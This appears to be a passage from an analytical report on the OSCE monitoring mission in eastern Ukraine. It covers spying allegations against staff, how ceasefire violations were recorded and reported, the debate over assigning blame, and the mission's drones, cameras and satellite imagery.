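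ARD's journalists had received a data carrier that they described as a copy of what the staff member had given to an FSB officer. According to UNIAN's *Spies in OSCE Donbas mission*, its contents included the locations of surveillance cameras in the conflict area, monitors' telephone numbers and blood groups, and notes on their weaknesses. The notes described one monitor as loving money and another as a binge drinker who had slept through a patrol. Hromadske's *OSCE’s Alexander Hug Responds to Alleged Spy Leak* also mentioned financial details.

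If the files were genuine, the private information may have been more damaging than the operational documents. An intelligence service looking for informants would want to know which monitors had debts or drank too much, and it could use this against monitors of any nationality.

The mission responded cautiously. In its official statement, the OSCE expressed concern about "any alleged breach of its security" and promised to examine the allegations. AFP's *OSCE Ukraine mission says claim of Russian spying 'big blow'* (2018) quotes a media officer, Iryna Korobko, who said more directly that the mission would look into "what happened and how". Ukrinform's *Ukraine wants to know what OSCE is doing to prevent Russian espionage* reports that Ukraine's Foreign Ministry asked what the mission would do to stop it happening again.

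ARD had documents and an account of where they came from. Unless they were forged, the documents suggest that somebody had taken information out of the mission. The claims that they went to the FSB and that a staff member delivered them were still allegations when the mission issued its statement.

In the Atlantic Council's *Russia has no place in the OSCE special monitoring mission in Ukraine* (2018), Paul Niland, an Irish writer living in Ukraine, called on the OSCE to remove all Russians from the mission. He wrote that ARD had alleged that Russian monitors with links to military intelligence were collecting personal information about their colleagues. RFE/RL and DW were more cautious about who was responsible, describing the source of the leak as "likely" a staff member.

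### Suspicion of Ukrainian staff

Russia made similar accusations against the mission's Ukrainian employees. The FSB announced that it had detained an interpreter who had worked for the mission in the part of the Luhansk region held by the armed formations. It accused him of giving the SBU information on troop and equipment movements, unit locations and commanders' telephone numbers, according to *Russia detains OSCE monitor, accuses him of spying for Ukraine*. The FSB did not say when or where on Russian territory it had detained him. It said he had confessed, but a confession in the custody of an intelligence service is weak evidence.

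The accusation was at least plausible about what an interpreter could learn. Language assistants went on patrols and sat in on conversations with local commanders, and many had homes and families in the region. As Ukrainian citizens, they had an obvious reason to want Ukraine to win. None of this shows that any of them passed on information. The same caution applies to the Russian monitors, because the public evidence against them was often just as circumstantial.

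Ukrainian staff faced far more severe consequences than Udovichenko. The mission sent him home, whereas Russia imprisoned local employees after the 2022 invasion. ULAG's *OSCE Current and Former Staff Members’ Joint Letter* (2025) called for the release of three whom Russia was still holding.

### Nationality at the checkpoints

Ukrainian soldiers sometimes asked monitors their nationalities before letting them through. At a checkpoint near Raihorodka, 34 km north-west of Luhansk, soldiers held a patrol for 15 minutes until the monitors answered. Soldiers in Volnovakha, a government-held town in the Donetsk region, asked the same question. Kyiv Post's *OSCE mission reports restrictions for its monitors in Ukraine* describes both incidents, based on one of the mission's reports.

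The delay at Raihorodka was short, but the question reflected a wider policy concern. Härtel and colleagues report that Kyiv justified some restrictions on patrols by citing the risk that Russian or pro-Russian monitors would use inspections for military reconnaissance. The presence of Russian monitors therefore reduced the mission's access to government-held areas, even if none of them was spying. It also gave Ukrainian commanders an excuse when they wanted to keep a patrol out for other reasons.

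Härtel and colleagues think the Russian monitors made the mission more acceptable on the other side of the contact line. Friedrich and Mackiewicz describe many obstructions by the armed formations there, but no case in which the formations turned monitors away because of their nationality. Being Russian did not guarantee a monitor's safety, however. The groups behind the May 2014 abductions held the Russian along with citizens of Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. The armed formations also later restricted the mission's movements much more often than the Ukrainian government did. Any goodwill the Russian monitors brought was evidently limited, although the mission might have had even less access without them.

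### Whether parties to a conflict should supply monitors

Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that a state that is party to a conflict should not contribute staff to the mission monitoring its ceasefire. The way secondment works strengthens their case. Russia could nominate an intelligence officer as a monitor, whereas an intelligence service that wants a Danish monitor as an informant has to recruit one and risks exposure if the monitor refuses. Russia could also recall a monitor who displeased it, so even an honest Russian had reason to be careful about what he reported. Whether or not it was justified, the suspicion of Russian monitors increased distrust within the mission and damaged its credibility in Ukraine.

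In 2014, though, the OSCE could hardly have banned staff from the parties to the conflict, because its members did not agree on who the parties were. When the Kyiv Post asked whether citizens of an aggressor should serve as monitors, Sharma replied that there was no consensus that Russia was an aggressor or a party to the conflict. The ban would have applied to Russians only if Russia had accepted that it was a party.

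Russia would also have had to approve a mission that excluded it. Zannier's account suggests that it would have refused, at least early in the talks. The threat of a European mission might have persuaded it to agree, but Zannier had doubts about that option. A ban would probably have delayed the OSCE mission and reduced its access to the areas held by the armed formations, or prevented the mission altogether.

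Niland proposed that the OSCE get around Russia's veto by invoking "consensus minus one", its exception for serious violations. The other 56 states would have had to agree, and Russia could still have blocked the next renewal of the mandate unless they used the exception again. A vote in Vienna also would not have opened any checkpoints in Donetsk.

Russia's consent had limited value, however. It allowed the mission to operate for eight years, but with no access to Crimea, little to the border, and frequent obstruction elsewhere. Including Russian monitors may have helped to start the mission, but it did not stop Russia from closing it down in 2022.

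Another objection to a ban is that it would not have stopped the leaks. Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees suggested that monitors of other nationalities had also passed information to the Kremlin or the armed formations. Friedrich and Mackiewicz warn that keeping Russia out of a mission does not prevent it from influencing the people who remain. They recommend securing data better and giving staff only the information they need for their work.

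This is a good reason to add other safeguards to a ban, but not to go without one. Recruiting foreigners takes more effort than sending one's own officers, and some attempts will fail. Restricting access to files would be useful with or without a ban, but monitors who cannot see earlier patrols' records are less likely to notice that a gun has moved.

A ban on everyone with a stake in the conflict would also have excluded the Ukrainian staff. Friedrich and Mackiewicz direct their recommendation at states that contribute personnel, so it does not clearly apply to people the mission hired locally. Yet Russia regarded these employees much as Ukraine regarded the Russian monitors. The mission could not have operated without them because many monitors needed interpreters to talk to residents. Any future mission in Ukraine will probably also have to decide what its local staff may see and how to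 protect them.

The recommendation makes more sense for a new mission than it would have in 2014, because Russia is now fighting openly and there is little doubt who the parties are. But Russia would still have to let monitors into the territory it holds. Friedrich and Mackiewicz see an advantage in working through an organisation that Russia belongs to, because both sides would have to guarantee the monitors' safety. Russia could again ask for places on the staff in return.

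If negotiators had to accept Russian monitors, they could at least change how they were hired. Friedrich and Mackiewicz recommend recruiting more specialists directly, mainly to get people with the right skills. If the mission also recruited citizens of the warring states this way, it could look for its own candidates and dismiss them without consulting their governments. Moscow would no longer choose which Russians the mission could consider, but the risk of spying would remain because a government can put pressure on its citizens whoever employs them.

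## How sightings became public reports and why the reports were disputed

Monitors of every nationality had to record what they saw and heard in a standard format, and staff in Kyiv and Vienna reviewed their notes before publication. This limited what one biased monitor could put into a report. It did less to prevent omissions, because an editor in Kyiv could not know what a patrol had seen but left out.

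### From a patrol to the daily report

At 20:58 on 19 July 2016, monitors in Horlivka, a city north-east of Donetsk held by the armed formations, heard two explosions about 3 km to the west, which they judged to be 82 mm mortar shells landing. Over the next half hour they heard bursts from the 30 mm cannon of an infantry fighting vehicle, then a heavy machine gun, then two more mortar shells. The OSCE listed all of these in a table of ceasefire violations.

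Each row gave the monitors' position, the distance and direction of the event, the number of shots or explosions, the time, and the type of weapon, if known. It also showed whether the monitors had heard the event or a camera had recorded it. The monitors classed an explosion as "outgoing" if a weapon had fired nearby, as an "impact" if a shell had landed, and as "undetermined" if they could not tell.

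Monitors estimated much of this by ear. In a note to a later table, the OSCE (2019) warned that the distances, directions and weapon types were the monitors' own assessments and "not always necessarily precise". When distance or bad weather prevented an assessment, they entered "N/K", for not known. OSCE states ran courses for monitors on identifying weapons, and the mission later opened a training centre in Kramatorsk.

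The table included only violations the mission had observed directly. If a resident described shelling from the night before, a patrol could look for craters and report the damage, but the resident's account did not add to the count. When two patrols recorded the same explosion, the mission counted it once. If one patrol logged an explosion 4 km to its east at 21:05, and another patrol, 7 km east of the first, logged one 3 km to its west a minute later, they had probably recorded the same explosion. But because patrols judged these distances by ear, staff could wrongly merge two explosions or count one twice.

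The monitoring teams sent their observations to the Reporting and Political Analysis Unit in Kyiv, which combined them with material from the mission's operations, information and human rights staff. The deadline was tight. The OSCE's *Daily Report 219/2019* (2019), for example, used information received by 19:30. The draft then went to the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and to the country chairing the organisation, which checked it for clarity and errors. The chair cleared every report and had final responsibility for it, because a report could have political consequences.

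Russia had less power over the reports than over the mandate. It could complain about a report but could not veto one, because the Permanent Council did not have to agree on the text. Russia also never chaired the OSCE during the mission's eight years.

### Daily reports for the public, weekly reports for governments

Most OSCE field operations report once a month. The mission began issuing public daily reports on 14 April 2014, about three weeks after the first monitors arrived. No OSCE field operation had done this before. The OSCE says it did so because events in Ukraine were moving quickly and demand for accurate information was strong.

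Härtel and colleagues found that the mission's early reports covered protests and politics all over the country, but that by October 2019 they mostly described the situation in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. For urgent news, the mission wrote separate "spot reports". One, on 4 September 2014, described heavy fighting around the port of Mariupol and residents' fears of an attack on the city.

The weekly reports were more analytical and went only to the OSCE states. They contained charts of violations, maps of hotspots, patrol routes and drone flights, and the locations of blocked patrols and jammed drones. The restriction kept this material from journalists and the public, but Russia and Ukraine, the two governments with the most military use for it, received it as OSCE states. The armed formations were not on the distribution list, but Moscow could pass the reports to them.

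The chief monitor also reported to the Permanent Council about every three months, and senior staff gave governments informal briefings. In its first five years, the mission issued 23 longer reports on particular subjects. Fifteen dealt with the lives and rights of civilians, including displaced people and those living near the contact line.

The mission published daily, which made it the main source of information on the conflict for governments, researchers and the media. Outsiders could also reinterpret its evidence. For example, the Ukrainian volunteer group InformNapalm based some of its publications on data and images from the reports and added its own analysis.

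The daily schedule left little time for analysis. The OSCE concedes that a large mission cannot always corroborate and analyse its information within a day, and that the detail can confuse non-experts. After several years, both the writers and the readers were tired of the reports, which many found dry. The mission responded by shortening the text and adding graphics. PeaceLab's *More than Counting Shots* (2020) urged Germany to press for longer reporting cycles and a full analysis of the conflict. The mission was already writing a more analytical weekly report, so publishing that report without the patrol routes might have met part of this criticism with little extra work.

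### What the violation counts measured

The mission counted each shot, burst or explosion as one violation, its spokesperson said in Ukrinform's *SMM explains how it records ceasefire violations*. A five-shot burst from the cannon near Horlivka therefore counted the same as a single rifle shot or a mortar shell that destroyed a house. The totals roughly measure how often people fired weapons but are a poor measure of the harm done. They also differ from the Ukrainian military's figures, which covered only the shelling of its own positions.

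| Year | Ceasefire violations recorded |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 316,397 |
| 2017 | 401,336 |
| 2018 | 312,544 |
| 2019 | 299,633 |
| 2020 | 134,767 |
| 2021 | about 100,000 (estimate, including early 2022) |

The figures up to 2019 come from the OSCE's five-year study, and the 2020 figure comes from the Kyiv Post. The 2021 figure is a rough calculation. The mission recorded more than 6,300 violations from 27 July 2020 to January 2021, according to Ukrinform's *Number of ceasefire violations in Donbas decreased by 55% in 2020*. Subtracting these from the mission's running total in early February 2022 leaves about 100,000 for the 13 months in between.

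The OSCE calls the counts "indicative" because monitors could not be everywhere all the time. The counts could show where the violence was concentrated and whether it was rising or falling, but they did not include every violation. Even the trends could be misleading when the mission's ability to detect violations changed.

Better detection could raise the mission's count of violations even if the fighting stayed the same or eased. Suppose that 1,000 explosions occur along one stretch of the contact line every month and that patrols detect 40 per cent of them, so the mission reports 400 violations. If it then installs a camera that works at night and the share detected rises to 70 per cent, the next month's count is 700, an increase of 75 per cent with no change in the violence. If the number of explosions instead fell to 700, the mission would record 490, still more than the original 400.

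Nobody knew what share of explosions the mission was detecting, since calculating it requires the true number of explosions. If the share were known, correcting the counts would be easy, because 400 divided by 0.4 and 700 divided by 0.7 both give 1,000. The published tables gave the position and method of each observation, so a careful reader could leave out the new camera and compare only the places that the mission had covered in the same way in both months. In the example, the patrol count would still be about 400.

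The OSCE's own figures contain an example of this problem. Its total for 2015 is only 78,211, even though the year began with the battles for Donetsk airport and Debaltseve. The OSCE marks the 2015 data as incomplete, and a chart that omitted this warning would misleadingly make 2016 look four times as violent. Counts could also fall because equipment failed. *Daily Report 219/2019* noted that the camera in Chermalyk was not working, so the total may have left out explosions the camera would have recorded.

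Military exercises also distorted the counts. The mission recorded more than 1,500 violations on 8 September 2021, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE records over 1,500 “silence” breaches in Donbas on Sep 8*. Of these, 1,090 were in the Donetsk region, nearly all near Zernove, in territory held by the armed formations. The monitors assessed them as a live-fire exercise. The exercise broke the 2016 agreement on training near the contact line, so the mission was right to count it, but a reader who saw only the total could have mistaken it for heavy fighting.

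Small changes in the yearly figures therefore mean little. The 4 per cent fall between 2018 and 2019 could reflect a few broken cameras or a change in patrol routes. In 2020, however, the shooting must have declined. After a new ceasefire began on 27 July, the daily average of recorded violations dropped from 623 to 33. For weaker monitoring to explain this, the mission would have had to start missing almost 19 of every 20 violations it had been catching.

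UNIAN reported that four hotspots accounted for about 76 per cent of the violations recorded in 2020. These were no doubt among the most violent places, but the mission also had reason to concentrate its people and cameras there, which would make quieter areas look quieter than they were.

### How readers worked out who had fired

The mission declined to assign blame because the OSCE thought acting as an arbiter would compromise its impartiality. The five-year study recommends that future missions follow the same rule.

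The mission could be more specific about who was responsible for weapons in forbidden areas, because it usually knew who controlled the ground. In 2018 it recorded 3,818 cases of weapons in violation of the withdrawal lines. Härtel and colleagues report that 43 per cent involved government forces and 57 per cent the armed formations. Readers had no similar breakdown for that year's 312,544 ceasefire violations.

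Monitors could often make a good guess about which side had fired. If a patrol in a government-held town 3 km west of the contact line heard outgoing mortar fire 2 km further west, Ukrainian forces had almost certainly fired, because the sound came from well inside government territory. If the patrol heard an impact in the same place, the shell had probably come from the other side. The weapon type narrowed the possible firing positions, because an 82 mm mortar has a range of only a few kilometres. A visit to the crater might also show the direction the shell came from.

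These guesses were least reliable near the contact line, where most of the fighting happened and a small error in the estimated distance could put a mortar on the wrong side. Often the monitors could not even tell whether they had heard a weapon firing or a shell landing. Between 23 and 27 December 2021 the mission recorded 110 explosions in the Donetsk region, of which 12 were outgoing, three were impacts and 95 were undetermined, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records almost 800 ceasefire violations over four days*. All 30 explosions in the Luhansk region were undetermined. In this small sample from one winter week, the monitors could tell firing from impact, the first step towards identifying the shooter, for only 15 of 140 explosions.

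Governments drew their own conclusions, and both sides quoted the reports as proof that the other was breaking the Minsk agreements. In the Permanent Council, some states complained that the mission was not specific enough about the source of fire and asked it to assign blame directly.

### Complaints from both sides

Many Ukrainians believed that the monitors favoured the armed formations. Ukrinform introduced its interview *Alexander Hug, Principal Deputy Chief Monitor of the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission* by mentioning complaints about the monitors' "undue loyalty" to "terrorists" and about incomplete assessments. Some Ukrainian media claimed that the mission recorded only crimes by Ukrainian troops. Härtel and colleagues call such reports distorted, and the 2018 weapons figures contradict the idea that the mission looked at only one side.

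A more serious accusation was that the mission gave away Ukrainian positions. On 22 January 2017 Hug said in Donetsk that he had seen Ukrainian forces setting up new positions near the Donetsk filter station, a water plant on the front line, and warned of what would happen if this continued. After fighting broke out there, the news site Ukrainska Pravda suggested that his remarks, which Russian media had quoted, might have provoked the armed formations. The order of events does not prove that they did. A few days later Hug told the same site that both sides were violating the ceasefire, regardless of who provoked whom. The mission also helped arrange a truce so that technicians could repair the station, which Kyiv welcomed.

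The incident shows that even an accurate public report could affect the fighting. Reporting fresh trenches might embarrass an army into stopping, or it might show the enemy where to aim. The mission had already decided to withhold the details of stored weapons for this reason, but it had to report new positions at the front. Leaving them out would have hidden a breach from the other side and from the public.

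The mission's careful language about Russia also caused trouble. In October 2018 the American magazine *Foreign Policy* quoted Hug as saying that the OSCE had not seen direct evidence of Russian involvement in eastern Ukraine. The magazine later removed the remark, explaining that it "did not convey his intended view". Many readers would have taken the original quote as support for Moscow's denials. Monitors could rarely reach the border, so an absence of direct evidence would have meant little.

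Kyiv also wanted the reports to cover more. In July 2019 its delegation in Vienna asked for the daily and weekly reports, and the chief monitor's reports to the Council, to include more information on religious communities, free expression and access to Ukrainian-language media in the areas outside government control. It also asked for closer attention to Russia's military build-up in the Sea of Azov and the Black Sea. The OSCE explains the thin coverage of human rights by saying that these subjects need context and did not always suit a short daily report. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a reason to publish more than a daily report.

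Härtel and colleagues list no comparable complaints by Moscow or the armed formations about the reports. The OSCE mentions concerns that the mission paid more attention to one side of the contact line than the other, but does not say who raised them. Moscow and the armed formations would have had some grounds for this complaint, since patrols moved more freely in government-held areas and were more likely to find violations there. But this imbalance arose mainly because the armed formations obstructed patrols. Because of it, the 43 to 57 split in weapons violations probably understates the armed formations' share.

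The armed formations could also influence a report by choosing what the monitors saw. In Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE Secretary General accuses separatists of obstructing monitoring mission in Donbas*, Zannier, the secretary general, complained that the formations often admitted monitors only to areas that suited their aims, which risked turning the mission into propaganda. If a patrol visited a shelled street in Donetsk but not the mortar position a few streets away that had drawn the fire, its report would be accurate but omit half of the exchange.

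Russia similarly used reports from the OSCE observers at the Gukovo and Donetsk checkpoints, on its own side of the border. It cited them more often than the larger mission and presented their findings as confirmation that no Russian troops or weapons were crossing. Paul Picard, the observers' former chief, said that people in camouflage without insignia had crossed even at those checkpoints and had described themselves as volunteers.

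The mission answered its critics mainly by trying to make its reports accurate and consistent, giving its rotating staff written guidance and training. It also used drones to observe places that patrols could not reach, and it recorded refusals of access so that readers could distinguish areas without violations from areas without monitors. These measures dealt with errors and gaps, but they could not satisfy people who wanted the mission to say who was at fault.

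### Whether the mission should have assigned blame

Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, argues that the inability to attribute responsibility for violations and the failure to act on them substantially weakened the monitoring. The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* explains that both sides have more reason to cheat if nobody says who broke a ceasefire. Suppose one side commits 150 violations in a day and the other commits 50. A report that gives only the total of 200 embarrasses both equally, and the first side gains nothing by committing fewer unless readers can see each side's count.

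Reports that did not identify who was responsible for violence could even help a side that used it to pressure negotiators. One of Friedrich and Mackiewicz's interviewees said that Russia would often step up its military activity before meetings of the Trilateral Contact Group. Negotiators would then have learned from the daily reports that the fighting was getting worse but not who was responsible.

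The case against attribution is that unarmed monitors depend on the people they would be accusing. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021), a report based on workshops with practitioners and researchers, notes that the safety of monitors and their informants often depends on appearing neutral, and that punishing violations can make the parties defensive and less committed to the ceasefire. In Ukraine the mission also arranged local truces for repair crews, which needed commanders on both sides to co-operate. *Localized Ceasefires* treats the mission's limited ability to assign responsibility as a difficulty in that work, but a commander might have been less willing to agree to a truce arranged by monitors who had just blamed his unit for shelling a village.

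The mission never regularly assigned blame, so it is uncertain how much access it would have lost by doing so. Its neutrality did not secure good access, since the armed formations often turned patrols away even when it had not accused them of anything. But they could have expelled the mission from Donetsk and Luhansk, which they controlled and where it had offices. Russia could also have refused to renew the mandate years before it did.

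Naming violators would probably have helped less than Verjee's criticism might suggest, at least if nothing else had changed. Judging by the December 2021 figures, the monitors could not have identified the shooter in many cases. Even when the culprit was clear, violations rarely had consequences. Buchanan and colleagues describe the same problem in South Sudan, where monitoring had little effect on the violence because serious violations had no meaningful consequences. They conclude that information usually changes what the parties do only when it has political, economic or reputational consequences for them. Verjee likewise recommends agreeing in advance on consequences for violations. Without them, naming violators would have put the monitors' access at risk and done little more than strengthen the mission's public statements.

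There was a middle course between assigning blame every day and never assigning it. Buchanan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which monitors report what happened and a separate oversight body decides whether it was a violation and how to respond. The Joint Centre might have been that body, but its Russian and Ukrainian officers could not agree even on a shared log. A small team of analysts outside the conflict zone could instead have examined the few gravest incidents each month, such as the shelling of a town, by comparing craters, drone images and patrol notes. It could have published its findings some weeks later, and only where the evidence was strong.

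Patrols would still have faced some risk, since the armed formations would have known that the analysts were using the patrols' evidence. But most of the daily work would have stayed neutral, and the analysts would have had time to get the difficult cases right. Decision 1117 already required the mission to establish the facts about specific incidents, which include who fired a shell. The OSCE might therefore have been able to try this without a new mandate, although Russia could have objected at the next renewal.

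## Drones, cameras and satellite images

Patrols could report only what their members saw or heard, and much of the fighting happened in places they could not reach or at night, when they normally stayed in. Mines kept them out of fields, and after Joseph Stone's death in April 2017 the mission confined its patrols to hard-surfaced roads. Soldiers and fighters also turned them back on some of those roads.

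The mission bought equipment to fill these gaps. Its monitors had started in March 2014 with binoculars, ordinary cameras and mobile phones. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020) report in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* that about 60 per cent of the ceasefire violations the mission recorded between July and September 2019 happened at night, and that it recorded most of these night-time violations with technology.

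### A commercial contract instead of military drones

The OSCE began looking into drones before there was a ceasefire to monitor. In June 2014 Ukraine's new president, Petro Poroshenko, proposed a 10 km buffer zone along the Russian border, and drones were one way to watch it. The OSCE had never bought or flown any. It invited bids on 18 July. In September the Minsk Memorandum banned drone flights except the OSCE's.

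Several governments offered military reconnaissance drones instead. Germany, France, Italy and Russia made one such offer in Milan on 17 October 2014. The drones were unarmed, but armed soldiers in uniform would have come to protect them. The OSCE feared that this would undermine the mission's civilian character. The deployment would also have needed a new Permanent Council decision and an agreement on the soldiers' legal status, which Ukraine's parliament would have had to ratify.

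That agreement would probably have taken a long time, because the OSCE lacked legal status and its unarmed monitors had already had to wait for their immunities. The Ukrainian parliament also seems very unlikely to have welcomed an arrangement that might bring in armed Russians.

Switzerland, as chair of the OSCE, chose a commercial contract. The Austrian company Schiebel supplied four long-range drones, two ground control stations, six operators and three maintenance staff. The first flight took place near Mariupol on 23 October. Schiebel flew the drones under the mission's direction, with monitors close by, and the OSCE owned the data, as the OSCE (2014) announced that day.

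The first drone flight took place 48 days after the September Protocol, which is nearly seven weeks rather than the roughly six given in the OSCE's five-year study. The purchase took about three months from the invitation to bid, which was quick for an organisation with no experience of drones. The four governments made their offer in Milan six days before the commercial drones first flew, so turning it down caused no delay.

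### Small, mid-range and long-range drones

Schiebel's drones were large and flew from a fixed base. In November 2015 the mission began adding two smaller types that patrols could carry in their cars.

The smallest drones were off-the-shelf quadcopters, which have four rotors. They had a range of 3 to 5 km, were fairly cheap and required little training. Every monitoring team in the east soon had some, and by 2019 the mission had almost reached its goal of one for each patrol group. With a quadcopter, a patrol that had to stay on the asphalt could still inspect a trench or a shelled roof a few kilometres away. In one daily report from December 2019, the mission credited small drones with finding anti-tank mines on both sides of the contact line, Ukrainian soldiers digging, and a military presence in the security zone on more than a dozen occasions.

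Finding mines helped residents as well as patrols. In the months after the July 2020 ceasefire, the OSCE recorded three civilian casualties from shelling and 38 from mines and unexploded ordnance. Its monitors considered it safest to map minefields from the air.

Quadcopters could not stay up for long, and they flew low, which made them easy targets for gunfire and jamming. Bad weather grounded them. They also had no thermal cameras, so they were of little use after dark.

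The mid-range drones had fixed wings and a range of 15 to 30 km. Their main drawback, which Wittkowsky describes in the Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?* (2021), was that they needed soft ground to land on, and in eastern Ukraine soft ground might be mined. Some of the mission's drones, including a few prototypes, were unsuited to the cold winters and strong winds.

The long-range drone, Schiebel's Camcopter S-100, was a pilotless helicopter. The OSCE gives its range as about 200 km, Giardullo and colleagues as 160 km, and Peško as up to 250 km. Even the lowest figure is more than five times the range of any other drone the mission had. From 2016 the mission fitted these drones with thermal cameras so they could work at night. On the evening of 18 July 2016, one recorded an exchange of at least 47 mortar rounds near Yasynuvata, according to *Blinding the Eye in the Sky* by DFRLab,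 a research group that analyses public footage and data. DFRLab found that the mission's observations on the ground matched what the drone had filmed that month.

The long-range drones also let the mission see the border. In August and October 2018 it reported that one had filmed vehicles entering and leaving Ukraine on an unpaved road in the Donetsk region, at a place with no border crossing. They included a truck carrying an armoured personnel carrier. The mission released the footage, which more than 350,000 people watched on YouTube. It showed military equipment moving near a part of the border that the OSCE's observers at the two Russian checkpoints could not see, though it did not show who owned the vehicles or what the other trucks were carrying.

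Long-range drones took up almost 17 per cent of the mission's 2016 budget, or more than 16 million euros. They stopped flying on 3 August that year and resumed on 28 March 2018. Peško blames drawn-out contract negotiations. Giardullo and colleagues quote Walter Kemp, a former OSCE official, who wrote that the supplier ended the contract because it was losing too many aircraft. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that has to pay for every drone shot down will bargain hard over the next contract. The OSCE later agreed to share the risk with its supplier, and some states voluntarily contributed towards the cost.

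The gap covered all of 2017, the year the mission recorded the most ceasefire violations. During the gap, the mission had no thermal cameras in the air and had to rely on a few fixed ones on the ground.

### Fixed cameras and acoustic sensors

The mission installed its first fixed camera in January 2016 in Shyrokyne, a ruined village near Mariupol. It added two more near Donetsk airport in April and three in the disengagement areas in October. It had 24 camera systems by 2019 and 27 by April 2021. The cameras stood on mounts about six metres high, and some produced thermal as well as daylight images. An encrypted satellite link carried the images to Kyiv.

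Cameras could watch a hotspot day and night, which no patrol could do. But the mission had only 27 of them for a contact line of more than 400 km. Spaced evenly, they would have been about 16 km apart, and the mission had good reason to cluster them around hotspots and crossing points instead. Soldiers who knew where a camera stood could also move their mortars out of its view.

The cameras also needed electricity and repairs. The mission could not rely on the local grid, so it attached generators to most cameras. It needed security guarantees from the people a camera would monitor before installing or servicing it. Fog and snow reduced what the cameras could record. The OSCE's *Daily Report 274/2021* (2021), from an ordinary day in November, notes that the camera at the Maiorsk crossing point was out of service and that weather had limited some others.

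Some camera failures were deliberate. In October 2017 the mission reported that the armed formations in Luhansk had used a laser to blind its camera at Stanytsia Luhanska. The OSCE also recorded that small-arms fire damaged another camera, at the Oktiabr mine near Donetsk, in 2021.

Monitors often could not tell whether they had heard a gun firing or a shell landing. This was one of the mission's worst weaknesses, and acoustic sensors looked like a way to fix it. Hug, the deputy chief monitor, said in 2017 that the sensors could detect violations, show the direction they came from and sometimes locate the source. The mission tested them in 2017 and 2018. Giardullo and colleagues mention two sensors, which the mission had trouble installing. The researchers found no clear success by 2020, and the mission's public reports gave too little information for a proper assessment. The sensors were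 still at the pilot stage in 2021.

### Satellite images

In June 2015 the mission started using satellite images provided by the United States and the European Union, some of them from commercial satellites. In 2017 the EU's satellite centre delivered 510 products, or about ten a week, covering military equipment, training areas, railway stations and battle damage. Unlike drones, satellites could photograph depots deep in territory held by the armed formations without the risk of being shot down.

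Satellites pass over only at certain times, however, and clouds can block their view. An image can show that a howitzer was in a field on Tuesday morning, but not whether it fired that night. The mission therefore used satellite images mainly to follow changes over time, check other evidence, and plan patrol routes and drone flights. The images often arrived too late even for planning. Giardullo and colleagues blame a shortage of technical knowledge and a system that sent requests through headquarters.

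The mission also depended on Western governments for satellite images, and Moscow could easily question images from states that supported Kyiv. The mission could reduce that problem by sending a drone or a patrol to confirm what an image appeared to show, if the place was within reach.

### What the equipment found

The OSCE estimates that drones, mostly long-range ones, spotted about half of the weapons the mission found in violation of the Minsk agreements in 2019. Giardullo and colleagues give more detailed figures for July to September of that year.

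| How the mission found weapons in forbidden areas, July–September 2019 | Share |
|---|---|
| Long-range drones | 44% |
| Patrols | 34% |
| Small drones | 14% |
| Aerial and satellite images | 7% |
| Mid-range drones | 0.4% |

The drones together account for 58 per cent. The mid-range type contributed almost nothing, even though it could fly several times further than a quadcopter. Landing problems may be part of the reason, but the mission also had far more people who could launch a quadcopter at short notice.

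The results also fit the suspicion that patrols had been undercounting the armed formations' weapons. In that quarter, when long-range drones flew regularly, areas outside government control accounted for 80 per cent of the weapons violations, compared with 57 per cent in 2018. But the armed formations may have moved more weapons forward, and one quarter is a short period.

Wittkowsky wrote in 2021 that technical systems were recording most ceasefire violations. This made the reports more complete, but each new camera could also raise the violation count without any increase in shooting.

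Aerial images also showed how close soldiers were to civilians. *Analysis for Peace* describes pictures of both sides' military vehicles hidden under half-destroyed houses, or parked in or near schools and kindergartens. In June 2019 the mission released a three-dimensional model of two damaged villages, one on each side of the contact line, made from drone photographs. The video of the model was one of the mission's most popular, but stitching together hundreds of images took too long for a mission that reported every day.

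### Gunfire and jamming

On 2 November 2014, ten days after the mission's first drone flight, a vehicle-mounted anti-aircraft gun fired at one of its long-range drones near Shyrokyne, FlightGlobal reported. The drone was not damaged. The mission had already encountered jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone's navigation or control signal. In 2017 armed men took a small drone from monitors at gunpoint. In June 2018 the mission released a video of surface-to-air missiles fired at one of its long-range drones.

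The OSCE's figures for the resulting losses are inconsistent. Its five-year study counts 29 drones lost between October 2014 and the end of March 2019, with 67 per cent of the losses over non-government-controlled areas, 31 per cent over government-controlled areas and 2 per cent over the contact line. But one drone out of 29 is 3.4 per cent, so 2 per cent is less than one drone.

The smallest total that fits all three percentages is 42 (28, 13 and 1), though several larger totals also fit. Either the stated total or the percentages must be wrong, or they describe different sets of drones. The title of the OSCE's chart refers to drones "lost/damaged", so the percentages may include damaged ones, although a note limits the chart to drones that the mission could not recover. The percentages are still a reasonable guide to the split between the two sides, about two to one.

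The same chart divides the losses by cause. The two largest shares, 48 and 29 per cent, appear to be for probable jamming and for gunfire at small and mid-range drones. If so, deliberate interference caused at least three-quarters of the losses. That would match Wittkowsky's observation that people jammed the drones more often than they shot at them.

Jamming can reach across the contact line, so where a drone comes down does not necessarily show which side brought it down. The source of gunfire is easier to locate. In one autumn status report, the OSCE (2021) listed ten cases of small-arms fire at its drones, seven in non-government-controlled areas and three in government-controlled areas.

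Jamming became much more common in the mission's last years. Giardullo and colleagues, relying on research from 2016, put attacks of all kinds at almost two a week. In two weeks in January and February 2021 the mission counted 33 cases of probable jamming, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021). Later status reports from that year, which usually covered two weeks each, give 114 and 170 cases, so the rate seems to have risen about fivefold within the year. Some of the increase since 2016 must come from the mission having more drones and flying them more, so the number of cases per flight would be a better measure.

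On 6 April 2021, jamming prevented a long-range drone from taking off from its base in Stepanivka, a government-held village 54 km north of Donetsk. The OSCE (2021) noted that this had never happened before and that interference during take-off and landing had been increasing since 21 March. On another day that year, the OSCE reported, the mission lost one small drone to gunfire and another to interference, and a third came back damaged. The mission was still recording jamming on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, according to Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine*.

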